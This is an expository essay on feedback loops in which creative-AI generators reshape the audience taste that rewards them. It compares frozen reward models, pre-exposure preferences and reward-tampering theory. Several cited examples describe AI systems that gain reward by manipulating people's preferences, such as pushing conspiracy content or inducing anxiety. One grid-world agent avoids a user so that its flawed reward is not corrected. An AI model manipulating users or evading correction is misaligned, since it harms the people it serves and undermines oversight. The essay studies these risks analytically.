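# Anchoring rewards for creative AI to frozen preference models, unexposed raters and expert panels

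## How a generator can change the taste it is rewarded by

A generator is an AI model that produces creative work, such as stories, pictures or songs. Developers train it on a large stock of existing work, then often tune it with a reward, a number that rises when people like what it makes. The reward may come from listening time, users' choices among several drafts, or paid raters' judgments, all of which depend on people's taste. That taste depends partly on what people have already seen and heard, and a popular generator supplies a growing part of that. If its output changes what people like, it also changes what earns a high reward, and the next round of training tunes the generator to tastes that earlier rounds helped to change.

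One response is to base the reward on an anchor, a source of judgment that the generator has had no chance to shape. How much protection an anchor can give depends on how the feedback loop works, which starts when someone chooses between two works.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters usually see two works that answer the same prompt and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns a pile of such picks into scores. It gives each work a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers work $i$ to work $j$ at

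$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

The chance that one work is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring work about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%.

Developers also need scores for works that nobody has compared, so they fit a reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, then adjust the model until the probabilities in the formula match the picks in the data. The trained model can score any number of new works without asking anyone.

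Next, the generator produces works, the reward model scores them, and each training update makes high-scoring works more likely. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the update as maximising the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight, here $\alpha$, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from that of a reference version. A smaller $\alpha$ lets the generator move further from where it started in order to raise the average score.

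The method used for chatbots applies to creative media with little change. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the same comparison formula and penalty for image generators. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a story generator whose learned judge matched human creativity judgments 68% of the time. *MusicRL* (2024) is closer to the problem here because its comparisons came from people who were already using a music generator, MusicLM. Listeners preferred the retrained model to the base model 74% of the time, but MusicLM may have already influenced the taste of the users whose comparisons were used to retrain it.

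### How the loop closes

A frozen reward model, which developers leave unchanged while the generator trains and its audience changes, creates no feedback loop. The loop appears when developers collect new comparisons on the latest output, refit the reward model and train the generator again. They have good reason to do this, since an old reward model may incorrectly score works unlike any in its data.

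Refreshing the reward model can go wrong even if nobody's taste changes. Gauthier and colleagues show that changing the generator affects both its current score and the next reward model, which will learn from the generator's current output. Standard training ignores the second effect. In their analysis, the generator drifts toward works that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those works can reinforce the error. Their small-network tests suggest that this is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. They propose penalizing the generator's influence on the next reward model, which worked in a test with a small language model.

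Better measurement won't fix a change in taste. Even a reward model that perfectly captured the audience's current preferences could be scoring the generator against preferences the generator had produced.

Exposure, meaning contact with output that could change how a person judges later work, seems able to change taste. Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Taste in Art*, had people rate abstract paintings before and after a lecture. One group heard about histology and saw 41 slides of stained tissue. Afterwards they gave higher ratings only to Action Painting and Colour Field painting, the colourful, organic-looking styles that resemble such slides. A lecture on town history without pictures raised no ratings. People gave their second ratings straight after a single lecture, so the shift may not have lasted. Still, the slides weren't art, and liking moved toward paintings that shared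 their visual features. A generator could presumably shift taste the same way without showing anyone the same picture twice.

Longer contact can shift attitudes too. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) followed 110 people for 12 weeks and, in the middle four, sent them a daily mix of electronic music, a genre they didn't much know or like. The listeners became more open to it, and some of their stereotypes about it weakened. Both groups heard electronic music, one a more varied selection than the other, so the effect of exposure can be judged only against the listeners' own earlier answers. The tracks were also made by people and chosen by a recommender, rather than generated.

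The best evidence that a generator can influence people's taste concerns their choice of words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common in unscripted speech after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants adopted the chatbot's words after a short chat. But people may use a word without preferring prose that contains it. None of these studies tested directly whether people choose differently between two stories or two songs after months with a generator's output.

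### What happens when taste stays fixed

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the loop in which taste stays fixed and no reward model is needed. The image service Midjourney gives users four pictures per prompt, and users enlarge their favourite. The enlarged pictures went into a public dataset, JourneyDB, and later generators may well train on data like that. Users' picks thus act as a reward even if no developer intended one.

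When users choose among a very large number of candidates, each round of picking and retraining multiplies the probability of a work by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add to one. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{tr}$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning gives exactly the same result when the penalty for departing from the original generator has weight $1/t$, so each extra round weakens that penalty. They prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises each round in proportion to how much it varies across the output, and that this variation shrinks to zero. The generator eventually produces only works with the top score.

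Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the simulated chooser favoured airplanes, airplanes took over the output within ten rounds. The class shares also diverged when the chooser favoured the pictures an image classifier was most confident about, regardless of class, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same shift toward the best-liked class when choosers pick honestly. A loop can therefore narrow a generator's output even when taste doesn't change, so holding taste fixed may not be enough to prevent narrowing.

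### A model in which output and taste move together

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows the audience's taste to change. It describes each work $x$ by a unit vector of features $\varphi(x)$, which might stand for genre, tone or colour, and the audience's taste by a vector $w$ over the same features. A work's score is the match between the two, $r(x) = \langle w, \varphi(x)\rangle$. Each round has three steps.

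1. Users see $K$ works from the current generator and pick one, with probability proportional to $e^{\tau r(x)}$. The number $\tau$ sets how sharply they choose. With $K = 2$ and $\tau = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. The platform trains the next generator on a mixture: a share $\eta$ of users' picks and a share $1-\eta$ of fixed reference data, such as human-made work.
3. Taste drifts toward the new generator's average output at a rate $\beta$: $w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$, where $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the mean of the features over everything the generator now produces.

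If the platform trains on picks alone ($\eta = 1$), the output can hold steady only when every item still in it has the same score, since any item with a higher score gains on the rest. Each item therefore has one collapsed equilibrium, in which the generator produces only that item and the audience's taste has aligned with it. Which item wins depends on the initial output and taste. Wei and colleagues prove that if one item begins with a large enough lead in both, the share of everything else shrinks geometrically, which they call winner lock-in. The exception is two items with identical features, because picks can't separate them.

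The simulations behave as the theory predicts. When the simulated users started with a taste for airplanes, an image generator retrained on CIFAR-10 picks went from about 10% airplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they started with a taste for cats, it came to produce mostly cats. GPT-2, a small language model, went past 90% sports stories in ten rounds on news text. The users in all of these runs are a formula applied to a classifier's output. The runs test whether the mathematics holds when training is imperfect, but they don't show how real audiences drift.

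The third step is the doubtful one. It always moves taste toward the output at a constant rate, but people's taste doesn't change that consistently. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, tracked 125,000 streaming users through 40 plays of newly released songs and found that interest rose, peaked at about 12 plays, and then fell. Older studies disagree about the effect of repetition, perhaps partly because they gave people different tasks. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* notes that liking tends to rise when people see a work repeatedly and judge it later, and to fall when they must rate it every time.

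Evidence on AI systems is just as mixed, though much of it lies outside creative work. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. Yet *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that the appeal of a warm, relationship-seeking AI wore off over a month. In music, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that net interest in AI's use in making music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, while the supply of AI music was growing. That survey asked how people feel about AI in music, not which songs they'd choose without being told who made them, so taste for the sound and opinion of the AI label could move in opposite directions. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile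 with a rule that more output always means more liking.

Wei and colleagues discuss other rules, in which the response levels off or depends on how similar the output is to what people already like. These rules still pull taste toward the output, so the model still leaves out boredom and backlash. It also probably exaggerates the generator's power, because the audience encounters only the generator's work and nothing else changes the audience's taste. Real listeners also hear human musicians, and their preferences would shift somewhat even without a generator. The model is best read as an account of what the loop does if exposure mostly makes people like the output more, not as an estimate of how fast taste changes.

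### Anchoring the data

Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough reference data gives the system a single stable equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point. The proof needs very cautious conditions. At $\tau = 1$, it requires the share of picks, $\eta$, to be below about 0.0028, or more than 99.7% reference data in every round. In practice, much less reference data was enough. With 90% reference data and much sharper choosers ($\tau = 5$), class shares stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, whether the simulated audience started out favouring airplanes or cats. With 50% reference data, airplanes settled at around half of the output, and with 20%, the reference data only slightly slowed the takeover.

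A platform can also choose the reference set to protect particular kinds of work. In one test, four image classes each had to keep 8% of the output. An evenly spread reference set making up half of the training data kept none of them at that level. A set weighted toward the four classes succeeded with only a third of the data, at a somewhat higher cost. This protection assumes users pick honestly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* found that a limited amount of real data doesn't protect a generator against malicious picks.

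Reference data anchors what the generator learns from but not the reward, so the taste vector keeps following the output. At the model's stable equilibrium, taste equals the output's average features. Audiences that began with opposite preferences therefore eventually share the same one, which depends largely on the contents of the reference set. That may be acceptable to someone who wants variety, but it is a poor substitute for an anchored reward for someone who wants the generator to be rewarded for matching what people liked before it arrived, because those original preferences no longer affect the result.

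### Two styles, with and without a frozen judge

A small example separates the drift in taste from the narrowing of output. Styles A and B have no features in common, so their feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The generator makes 60% of its work in style A and 40% in style B. The audience likes both equally, $w = (0.5, 0.5)$, and its taste drifts at $\beta = 0.5$. We set $\tau = 1$, let users choose among very many candidates, and leave out reference data.

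In round one both styles score 0.5, so A's share stays at 0.600. But people have now seen mostly A, and their taste moves halfway toward the output, to (0.55, 0.45). In round two A scores 0.1 higher than B. This multiplies its odds against B, previously 1.5 to 1, by $e^{0.1}$ and raises its share to 0.624. Taste again moves halfway toward the output, A's lead in score widens to about 0.17, and its share reaches 0.664 in round three. The table compares this with two frozen judges.

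| Share of style A after round | Taste drifts from (0.5, 0.5) | Judge frozen at (0.5, 0.5) | Judge frozen at (0.55, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.647 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.600 | 0.669 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 0.600 | 0.712 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.600 | 0.803 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.917 |

If a frozen judge is perfectly indifferent, the mix of styles in the output stays where it began. Few real judges are, though, and even a slight preference of 0.55 to 0.45 compounds each round, so that style A makes up about 92% of the output after 20 rounds. Freezing the judge therefore stops the drift in taste but doesn't stop the output from narrowing. It does slow the narrowing considerably in this example, where style A passes 90% in 18 rounds with the slightly biased frozen judge, compared with seven when taste drifts.

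The image experiments support the same conclusion from different starting conditions. Wei and colleagues got their strongest concentration, over 95% airplanes, at $\beta = 0.01$, when taste barely moved. Faster drift slowed the concentration in these experiments because the audience began by wanting only airplanes, and the generator, which still made everything else, diluted that preference at first.

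Freezing the judge helps when the audience starts with a mild preference for the less common style, B, with $w = (0.45, 0.55)$. If taste drifts, A's share slips to 0.576 in the first round, but by then exposure has already tipped the audience toward A, which climbs to 0.97 by round ten. If the judge is frozen at the original preference, B overtakes A in round five and holds about 83% after 20 rounds. Only the frozen judge leads to a majority of the style people originally preferred, although B's share ends up too large for so slight a preference.

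Reference data reverses the narrowing. If the reference set is split evenly between the styles and makes up more than a third of each round's training data, the styles' shares return to 50–50 even while taste drifts. This also happens with the audience that preferred B.

Developers can try to hold the judgment itself steady with four kinds of anchor. They can reward the generator according to preferences that people held before exposure, usually stored in a frozen reward model. They can use rotating panels of unexposed raters, who haven't seen the generator's work, and replace them once they have. They can have an expert panel of trained critics or practitioners judge the work. Or they can keep the current audience as judge and subtract a penalty for the induced preference shift, which is how far people's preferences are estimated to have moved from where they would have been without the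 generator.

A frozen preference model becomes less accurate as works and tastes move away from the ones it was trained on. Expert panels can be criticized as elitist because a few trained people decide what a much larger public gets. An anchor strong enough to resist the generator's influence may also be unable to follow legitimate cultural change, where people come to like something new for their own reasons.

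## Rewarding by preferences people held before exposure

A developer could train a generator to satisfy the preferences people held before its release, and keep that standard for the rest of training however much their tastes later changed. The developer might record those preferences inaccurately, but the rule could also be the wrong goal even if the record were perfect.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a way to test such rules. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, and add a person whose scoring can change. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

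- a set $S$ of states of the outside world, such as what a listener has already heard
- a set $A$ of actions, such as which song to produce next
- a set $\Theta$ of evaluating states, where each $\theta$ covers everything in a person's head that affects how they score things, including taste, beliefs and mood
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each $\theta$, which gives every step a number
- a transition rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next world state and each next evaluating state

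The transition rule covers $\theta$ as well as $s$, so an action can change both the world and the person who will score it. The same listener may therefore score the same song differently at different times. This is harmless when one policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every $\theta$ the person could reach. Otherwise, the developer has to decide which scores to use.

### Three ways to score the same history

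Write $z_t$ for everything that happens at step $t$: the state of the world, the action and the state that follows. Over $H$ steps, the developer could add up any of these:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(z_t)$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(z_t)$$

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(z_t)$$

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step. Final reward scores the whole history by their preferences at the end, and initial reward scores it by their preferences at the start, $\theta_0$.

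Carroll and colleagues compare the three using a man called Bob, who is either in his natural state or in an influenced state in which he believes conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state or keeps him there, or it can do nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Natural Bob gives conspiracy content −100 and being left alone 10. Influenced Bob gives conspiracy content 100 and being left alone −100. Over five steps the totals are:

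| Scoring rule | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time, Bob starts natural | 50 | 300 |
| Final, Bob starts natural | 50 | 500 |
| Initial, Bob starts natural | 50 | −500 |
| Initial, Bob starts influenced | −500 | 500 |

Under real-time reward, the system loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increases its total reward if the interaction lasts at least three steps. Final reward is worse because the influenced Bob also judges the step that influenced him, which removes the initial loss and lets the system gain even if it acts only once. Initial reward gives the system no incentive to change Bob if he starts out natural.

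Suppose listeners hate a grating vocal style at first but later can't do without it. A music generator rewarded for live listening time does best by continuing to use the style despite early complaints, whereas one rewarded according to preferences that predate the style does best by never using it.

Existing training methods roughly resemble these rules. Recommenders that learn from clicks over a long period are close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on raters' comparisons is closer to final reward, because raters choose after reading the answers, which may already have flattered or misled them. Learning a reward model once and then training a system against it over long interactions can amount to initial reward.

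Whether a preference counts as held before exposure depends on how much reading is treated as one step. Someone who compares two stories has read both to the end, so the judgment comes after exposure to those stories, even if it comes before the years of reading that follow. Anchoring the reward to preferences from before exposure therefore guards against slow changes in taste, but it doesn't stop a single story from manipulating readers before they finish it.

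### Why real-time reward tends to favour influence

Bob's numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues consider settings with two evaluating states and no randomness, where the person cannot change back. They prove that if some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead earns more real-time reward by causing the change.

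Making a system look less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that always picks the item with the best predicted effect on a long-run measure, such as session length. If its developers keep refitting the predictions to new results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on what a long-range planner would do. The same could presumably happen to a music generator rewarded for how long the listener stays after each track, even though each training update concerns only one track.

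Real-time reward also adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they were on the same scale. In another example, the original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Both prefer being left alone by 5 points. Yet real-time reward favours influencing the person at every step except the last, because the changed self scores everything 20 points higher.

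The extra 20 points would never show up in the pairwise choices that some reward models learn from. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between scores, so these two selves would make identical choices. Star ratings would reveal the difference, but not whether the person was enjoying the work more or grading it more generously. Initial reward avoids the problem because all the scores come from one version of the person. That seems an advantage over real-time reward, even without considering manipulation.

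### Lock-in

The table's last row shows the first problem with initial reward. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, initial reward favours showing him conspiracies indefinitely. If he has a small chance of drifting back to his natural state on his own, the best policy is to influence him again when he does, even though Bob in his natural state would give that −100. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

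A creative audience could get stuck in the same way. Suppose listeners in the survey year prefer glossy pop, partly because radio stations play little else. Some later tire of it and begin to like rougher recordings, but a generator rewarded according to the survey year's preferences keeps producing glossy pop. If hearing more of a style makes people like it more, as in Wei and colleagues' model, the generator leads those listeners to prefer glossy pop again. Otherwise, they get music they no longer want.

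Bob's original self values conspiracy content for its own sake, so the system would show it to him whether or not it changed him. Carroll and colleagues also describe a case in which the system has an incentive to prevent a preference change. A person and a robot cook together in a video game, and at first the person enjoys only delivering finished dishes. Each onion the person puts in a pot moves their preference halfway toward handling onions, and someone who enjoys handling onions will deliver fewer dishes. A robot that maximises the original preferences would therefore block the person from picking up an onion, even when the onion would have raised the game score.

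The robot has this incentive because the player's actions depend on the player's taste and are scored by the original preferences. A story service would have a similar incentive if its fixed goal were to maximize the number of fantasy chapters each reader finished. It could raise that number by writing better fantasy or by hiding crime novels from them. Collecting new preferences may not undo lock-in either, since people whose old taste the system has preserved may report that taste again.

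A fixed record of people's preferences can also become inaccurate, even if it doesn't hold anyone back. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that models fitted to preferences recorded at a single time may not match people's later decisions.

### The would-be poet

Besides locking people into the preferences they already have, initial reward can push them away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's philosophy book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

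The original Derek wants to be a poet, so initial reward favours encouraging him and keeping him at it afterwards. Once he is living that life, Derek scores it at −10 per step. His later score doesn't enter the sum, so there is no mathematical limit to how bad the outcome can be for him. Real-time reward does better because it favours leaving Derek alone. Initial reward works well for Bob but fails Derek, final reward gives Bob the worst result, and none of the three rules handles both cases properly.

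A film viewer could be in Derek's position. Someone says in a survey that they want to watch only slow, difficult films, because that is the sort of viewer they'd like to be. The generator makes them nothing else. After two months they dread opening the app, but every evening has been a success according to the preferences they gave in the survey.

Boredom might look like a change in preferences. The listeners in Sguerra and colleagues' data eventually tired of new songs, so a judge whose ratings were fixed early would keep recommending a song for too long. Carroll and colleagues doubt that satiation should count as a change in preferences at all. If the state $s$ includes what the listener has already heard, the original preferences can give a high score to the third play and a low one to the fortieth. This works only if people can judge beforehand how the fortieth play will feel. Including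 the listening history also doesn't help with the case of Derek, who wanted the life of a poet whether or not it made him happy.

Derek's change of heart is a by-product of getting what he wanted, but in another example the system has to change the person to get the result. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. Under initial reward, the best policy is to make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks two, which is perfect by his original standard but scores −5 by his new one. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, but a similar case with reading is fairly ordinary. Someone who wants to finish two novels a month but manages only one could reach two with better novels, or with a service that makes them ashamed of how little they read.

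These examples prove that initial reward can favour influence, but they don't show how often it would, since Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers and tested no real audience. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how those functions change. They point out that this assumption strengthens the result, because the difficulty remains even with perfect information.

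### Learning preferences without steering them

Continuing to learn what people like could correct a bad starting point, but a system that learns its reward while trying to maximise it may be able to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. A system that must maximise the reward someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change that instruction, but one that must maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour's time can replace the instruction with its own.

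Rewarding a generator by the preferences people held before exposure prevents it from increasing its reward by changing what people like, which it could do if the reward came from fresh ratings by an audience that has been living with it. A third option is to reward it by the preferences people would have had if nobody had switched it on. The generator can't influence those either, but someone has to work out what they would have been.

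Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process may have. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. It is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the expected result. Write $\bar R(h)$ for the average reward function that the process would infer from a complete history $h$, weighted by probability. The process is unriggable if

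$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar R(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so from any point partway through. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking pays 10 and medicine pays 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals a fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, since the choice of parent matters whenever they disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

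In one odd result from simulations on a small grid, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that hasn't asked counts as undecided between the two careers. The agent learns not to ask and goes straight to the money. It scores 4.9 by its own accounting but −0.1 by the doctor standard, which either parent would have given it. An agent whose goal is fixed as whatever the mother would say scores 0.9 by that standard.

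If a generator's next reward model will learn from whoever responds, the generator could gain by attracting listeners who are easy to please, or by never showing certain work to listeners who would rate it poorly. Today's generators mostly don't plan this way, but a developer who chooses between versions by their ratings could accidentally select one that influences its ratings in these ways.

Unriggability alone gives weak protection. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose goal is to win, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can swap its goal for its opponent's. The process is unriggable because the program has a 50% chance of ending up with the goal of a white win whether or not it swaps. The program still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

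The stronger property has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A record of preferences from before exposure is protected because nobody can revise it in response to what the generator does, but this also means nobody can correct it when the audience changes for good reasons.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an alternative that lets learning continue. The agent treats people's intended preferences as unknown and their ratings as evidence about them. Under suitable assumptions, its only reason to affect the ratings is to make them more informative. However, it might still ask people too many questions, and the designer has to specify in advance how ratings relate to true preferences. The developer of a generator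 would therefore need to know how exposure distorts ratings, which is much of what they are trying to find out.

### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues also analyse an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which they call current-reward-function optimisation. At step $k$, the agent scores every future it can predict by the reward function in force at that step. It maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, which scores each future state $S_t$ by the function in force at time $t$. The agent therefore no longer gains by arranging to have an easier reward function later.

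This method matches initial reward at the first step, but afterwards the agent switches to the new reward function whenever the function changes. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, a system that replans this way at every step encourages the ambitious Derek but stops once he is unhappy, which seems better than holding him to his old wish. It leaves natural Bob alone, but if something else turns him into a conspiracy theorist, it starts supplying conspiracies. A developer who adopts this method gets a generator that follows its audience's changing preferences, but gives up the fixed record of what the audience used to like.

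The method has two versions, which treat corrections differently. Everitt and colleagues compare them in a grid world where the designers want diamonds but have mistakenly programmed a reward for rocks. If the agent passes a human user, the user fixes the mistake. In one version, the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. In the other, the agent plans as though its present reward function will always apply, so it has no reason to avoid the user, gets corrected, and gathers diamonds. A developer who might later want to replace an anchor needs the second version.

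Everitt and colleagues reach these results by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. An agent can have a reason to change something only if it lies on a path in the diagram from the agent's actions to its reward. The results depend on several assumptions, including that the reward function is private, meaning that it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. A file on a company's server can meet this condition, but an audience's taste can't, because taste affects what people play, buy and ask for.

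Charlie and the video-game cook are in trouble even though the system scores everything by their original preferences, because their tastes change what they do, and what they do counts toward the score. So the assurance that an agent has no reason to shift taste applies to a generator only if the score depends on the works alone. If a story's score comes from its text and a fixed set of preferences, changing the reader's taste can't raise it. But it can if the score includes chapters finished or songs replayed, however old the preferences are. Prompts could also give a generator a reason to shift taste. Users' taste shapes what they ask for, and some requests are easier to satisfy, so a generator that trains on live prompts might gain by changing what people request.

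### Shifting taste without a reason to

Suppose the developer closes all these paths. The generator then gains nothing by changing anyone's taste, but it may change people's taste anyway.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if the likely course of the person's evaluating states differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person, whether or not this helps to raise the reward. Their example is a system whose only goal is to act as randomly as possible. Changing people's preferences doesn't help it meet that goal, but its random behaviour might still change them. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the agent must gain from the change, so the random system has no incentive to influence anyone.

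*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tests removing the narrower kind of incentive in a grid world where a person blocks the shorter of two paths and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. The proposed agent scores its plans as if its own actions couldn't move the person, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer path. It can still respond if the person moves for some other reason. The paper treats user preferences in a simulated recommender the same way, as something the agent should have no incentive to change. But the method doesn't rule out accidental effects. It relies on these being milder than deliberate ones, and Carroll and colleagues note that the paper's own recommender simulation doesn't appear to support this.

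In Wei and colleagues' model, too, no step of the training involves a plan to change anyone, yet a feedback loop makes taste and output converge.

A frozen judge can have much the same effect. In the earlier example with two styles, the judge is frozen at 0.55 to 0.45. If the audience starts with that same slight preference for style A and its taste moves halfway toward the output each round, its taste reaches about 0.91 to 0.09 by round 20. The audience now strongly prefers style A, even though the judge hasn't changed and the generator gained nothing from the shift.

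Initial reward offers some reassurance to someone whose main worry is a generator that learns to manipulate people, provided the score depends only on the works. It offers much less to someone who wants the culture to stay as it was. Carroll and colleagues consider three other objectives that address influence more directly. One scores with the preferences people would have had without the system, another rules out any shift from those preferences, and the third allows only policies that every version of the person prefers to inaction.

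### Which version of a person to trust

Initial reward is one case of what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward, in which the developer picks a single evaluating state $\theta^*$ as the right one and scores everything by it. That state could also belong to a trained critic or an imaginary observer who is fully informed and unbiased. A wiser judge may improve the target, but the poet's problem can recur with any fixed judge, because optimizing for $\theta^*$ may still push people away from it.

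The scores alone don't determine which state the developer should favour. Carroll and colleagues show this by changing only the story in Bob's example. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, or would at least be less sure that it should leave her alone. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule based only on the scores and transitions must treat them alike. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that alignment remains underdetermined until someone makes assumptions about which evolving preferences should count.

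Cases like Diana's are common in art. A listener may find free jazz unbearable, hear a good deal of it, and be glad for the rest of their life that somebody persisted. Another may get hooked on a style built to be compulsive and be just as sincerely glad. Under initial reward, the generator gets no credit for either change. A developer can defend that as caution, but it means the generator will never lead anyone to a taste they would have rejected at the start.

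The case for privileging $\theta_0$ is that the generator did not influence it, but this doesn't make it a better judgment than the one people reach later. Even that independence depends on when the developer starts measuring. If an earlier model has already been popular for years, the developer may record preferences that the earlier model helped to create. The audience is then in the position of Bob in the table's last row, and initial reward will tend to keep it there.

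## Freezing a trained reward model

Developers who train image generators by reinforcement learning usually freeze the reward model already, though probably for convenience rather than to protect anyone's taste. They fit it to people's choices, then leave it unchanged while they train the generator to raise its score, usually with a KL penalty. *HPSv3++* (2026), which introduces an image reward model of the same name, notes that the main training methods all rely on a frozen reward model.

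If the choices date from before the generator's release, the frozen reward model is a working version of initial reward. But it can score work inaccurately even if everyone's taste stays the same. Newer generators may produce work unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on, and training may raise the score by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### What the comparisons contain

HPSv3++ updates an earlier reward model, HPSv3. *HPSv3* (2025) describes the data behind the earlier model, which consisted of about 1.5 million pairs. About 652,000 of these compared images from different generators with each other or with real photographs. Another 350,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, a web app whose visitors typed prompts and chose between the results, and 150,000 were choices by Midjourney users. Most of the rest came from older research datasets.

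For each pair, training lowers the quantity

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_l - r_w}\right)$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the image people preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model written as an error to reduce. It equals about 0.31 when the preferred image leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one.

To train a generator, the developers had it make several images for each prompt, scored them with HPSv3, and made the images that beat the group's average more likely. After 300 rounds of this training, an old version of Stable Diffusion produced more natural colours than the same generator trained on HPSv2, HPSv3's predecessor. Training on HPSv2 tended to add meaningless accessories and spots of light.

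HPSv3 is frozen, but it doesn't record people's tastes from before they were exposed to AI images. Midjourney's users were already choosing among its images, and Pick-a-Pic's visitors had come to the site to use an image generator. The annotators compared images from Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both released in 2024, when image generators had been popular for about two years. About 89% of the annotators were aged 18 to 40. The developers count their familiarity with current fashion trends as an advantage, which may suit a product but is an odd qualification for anchoring rewards to earlier tastes.

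Developers of story generators can get older data. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people answer the same prompt and readers upvote the answers they like. All 43,827 training pairs use stories posted before 2023, mostly between 2014 and 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so only about a month of the data overlaps with widespread AI text. The 2,480 test pairs come from after 2 January 2023, and some may include AI-written stories because the filters check votes, length and dates but not authorship.

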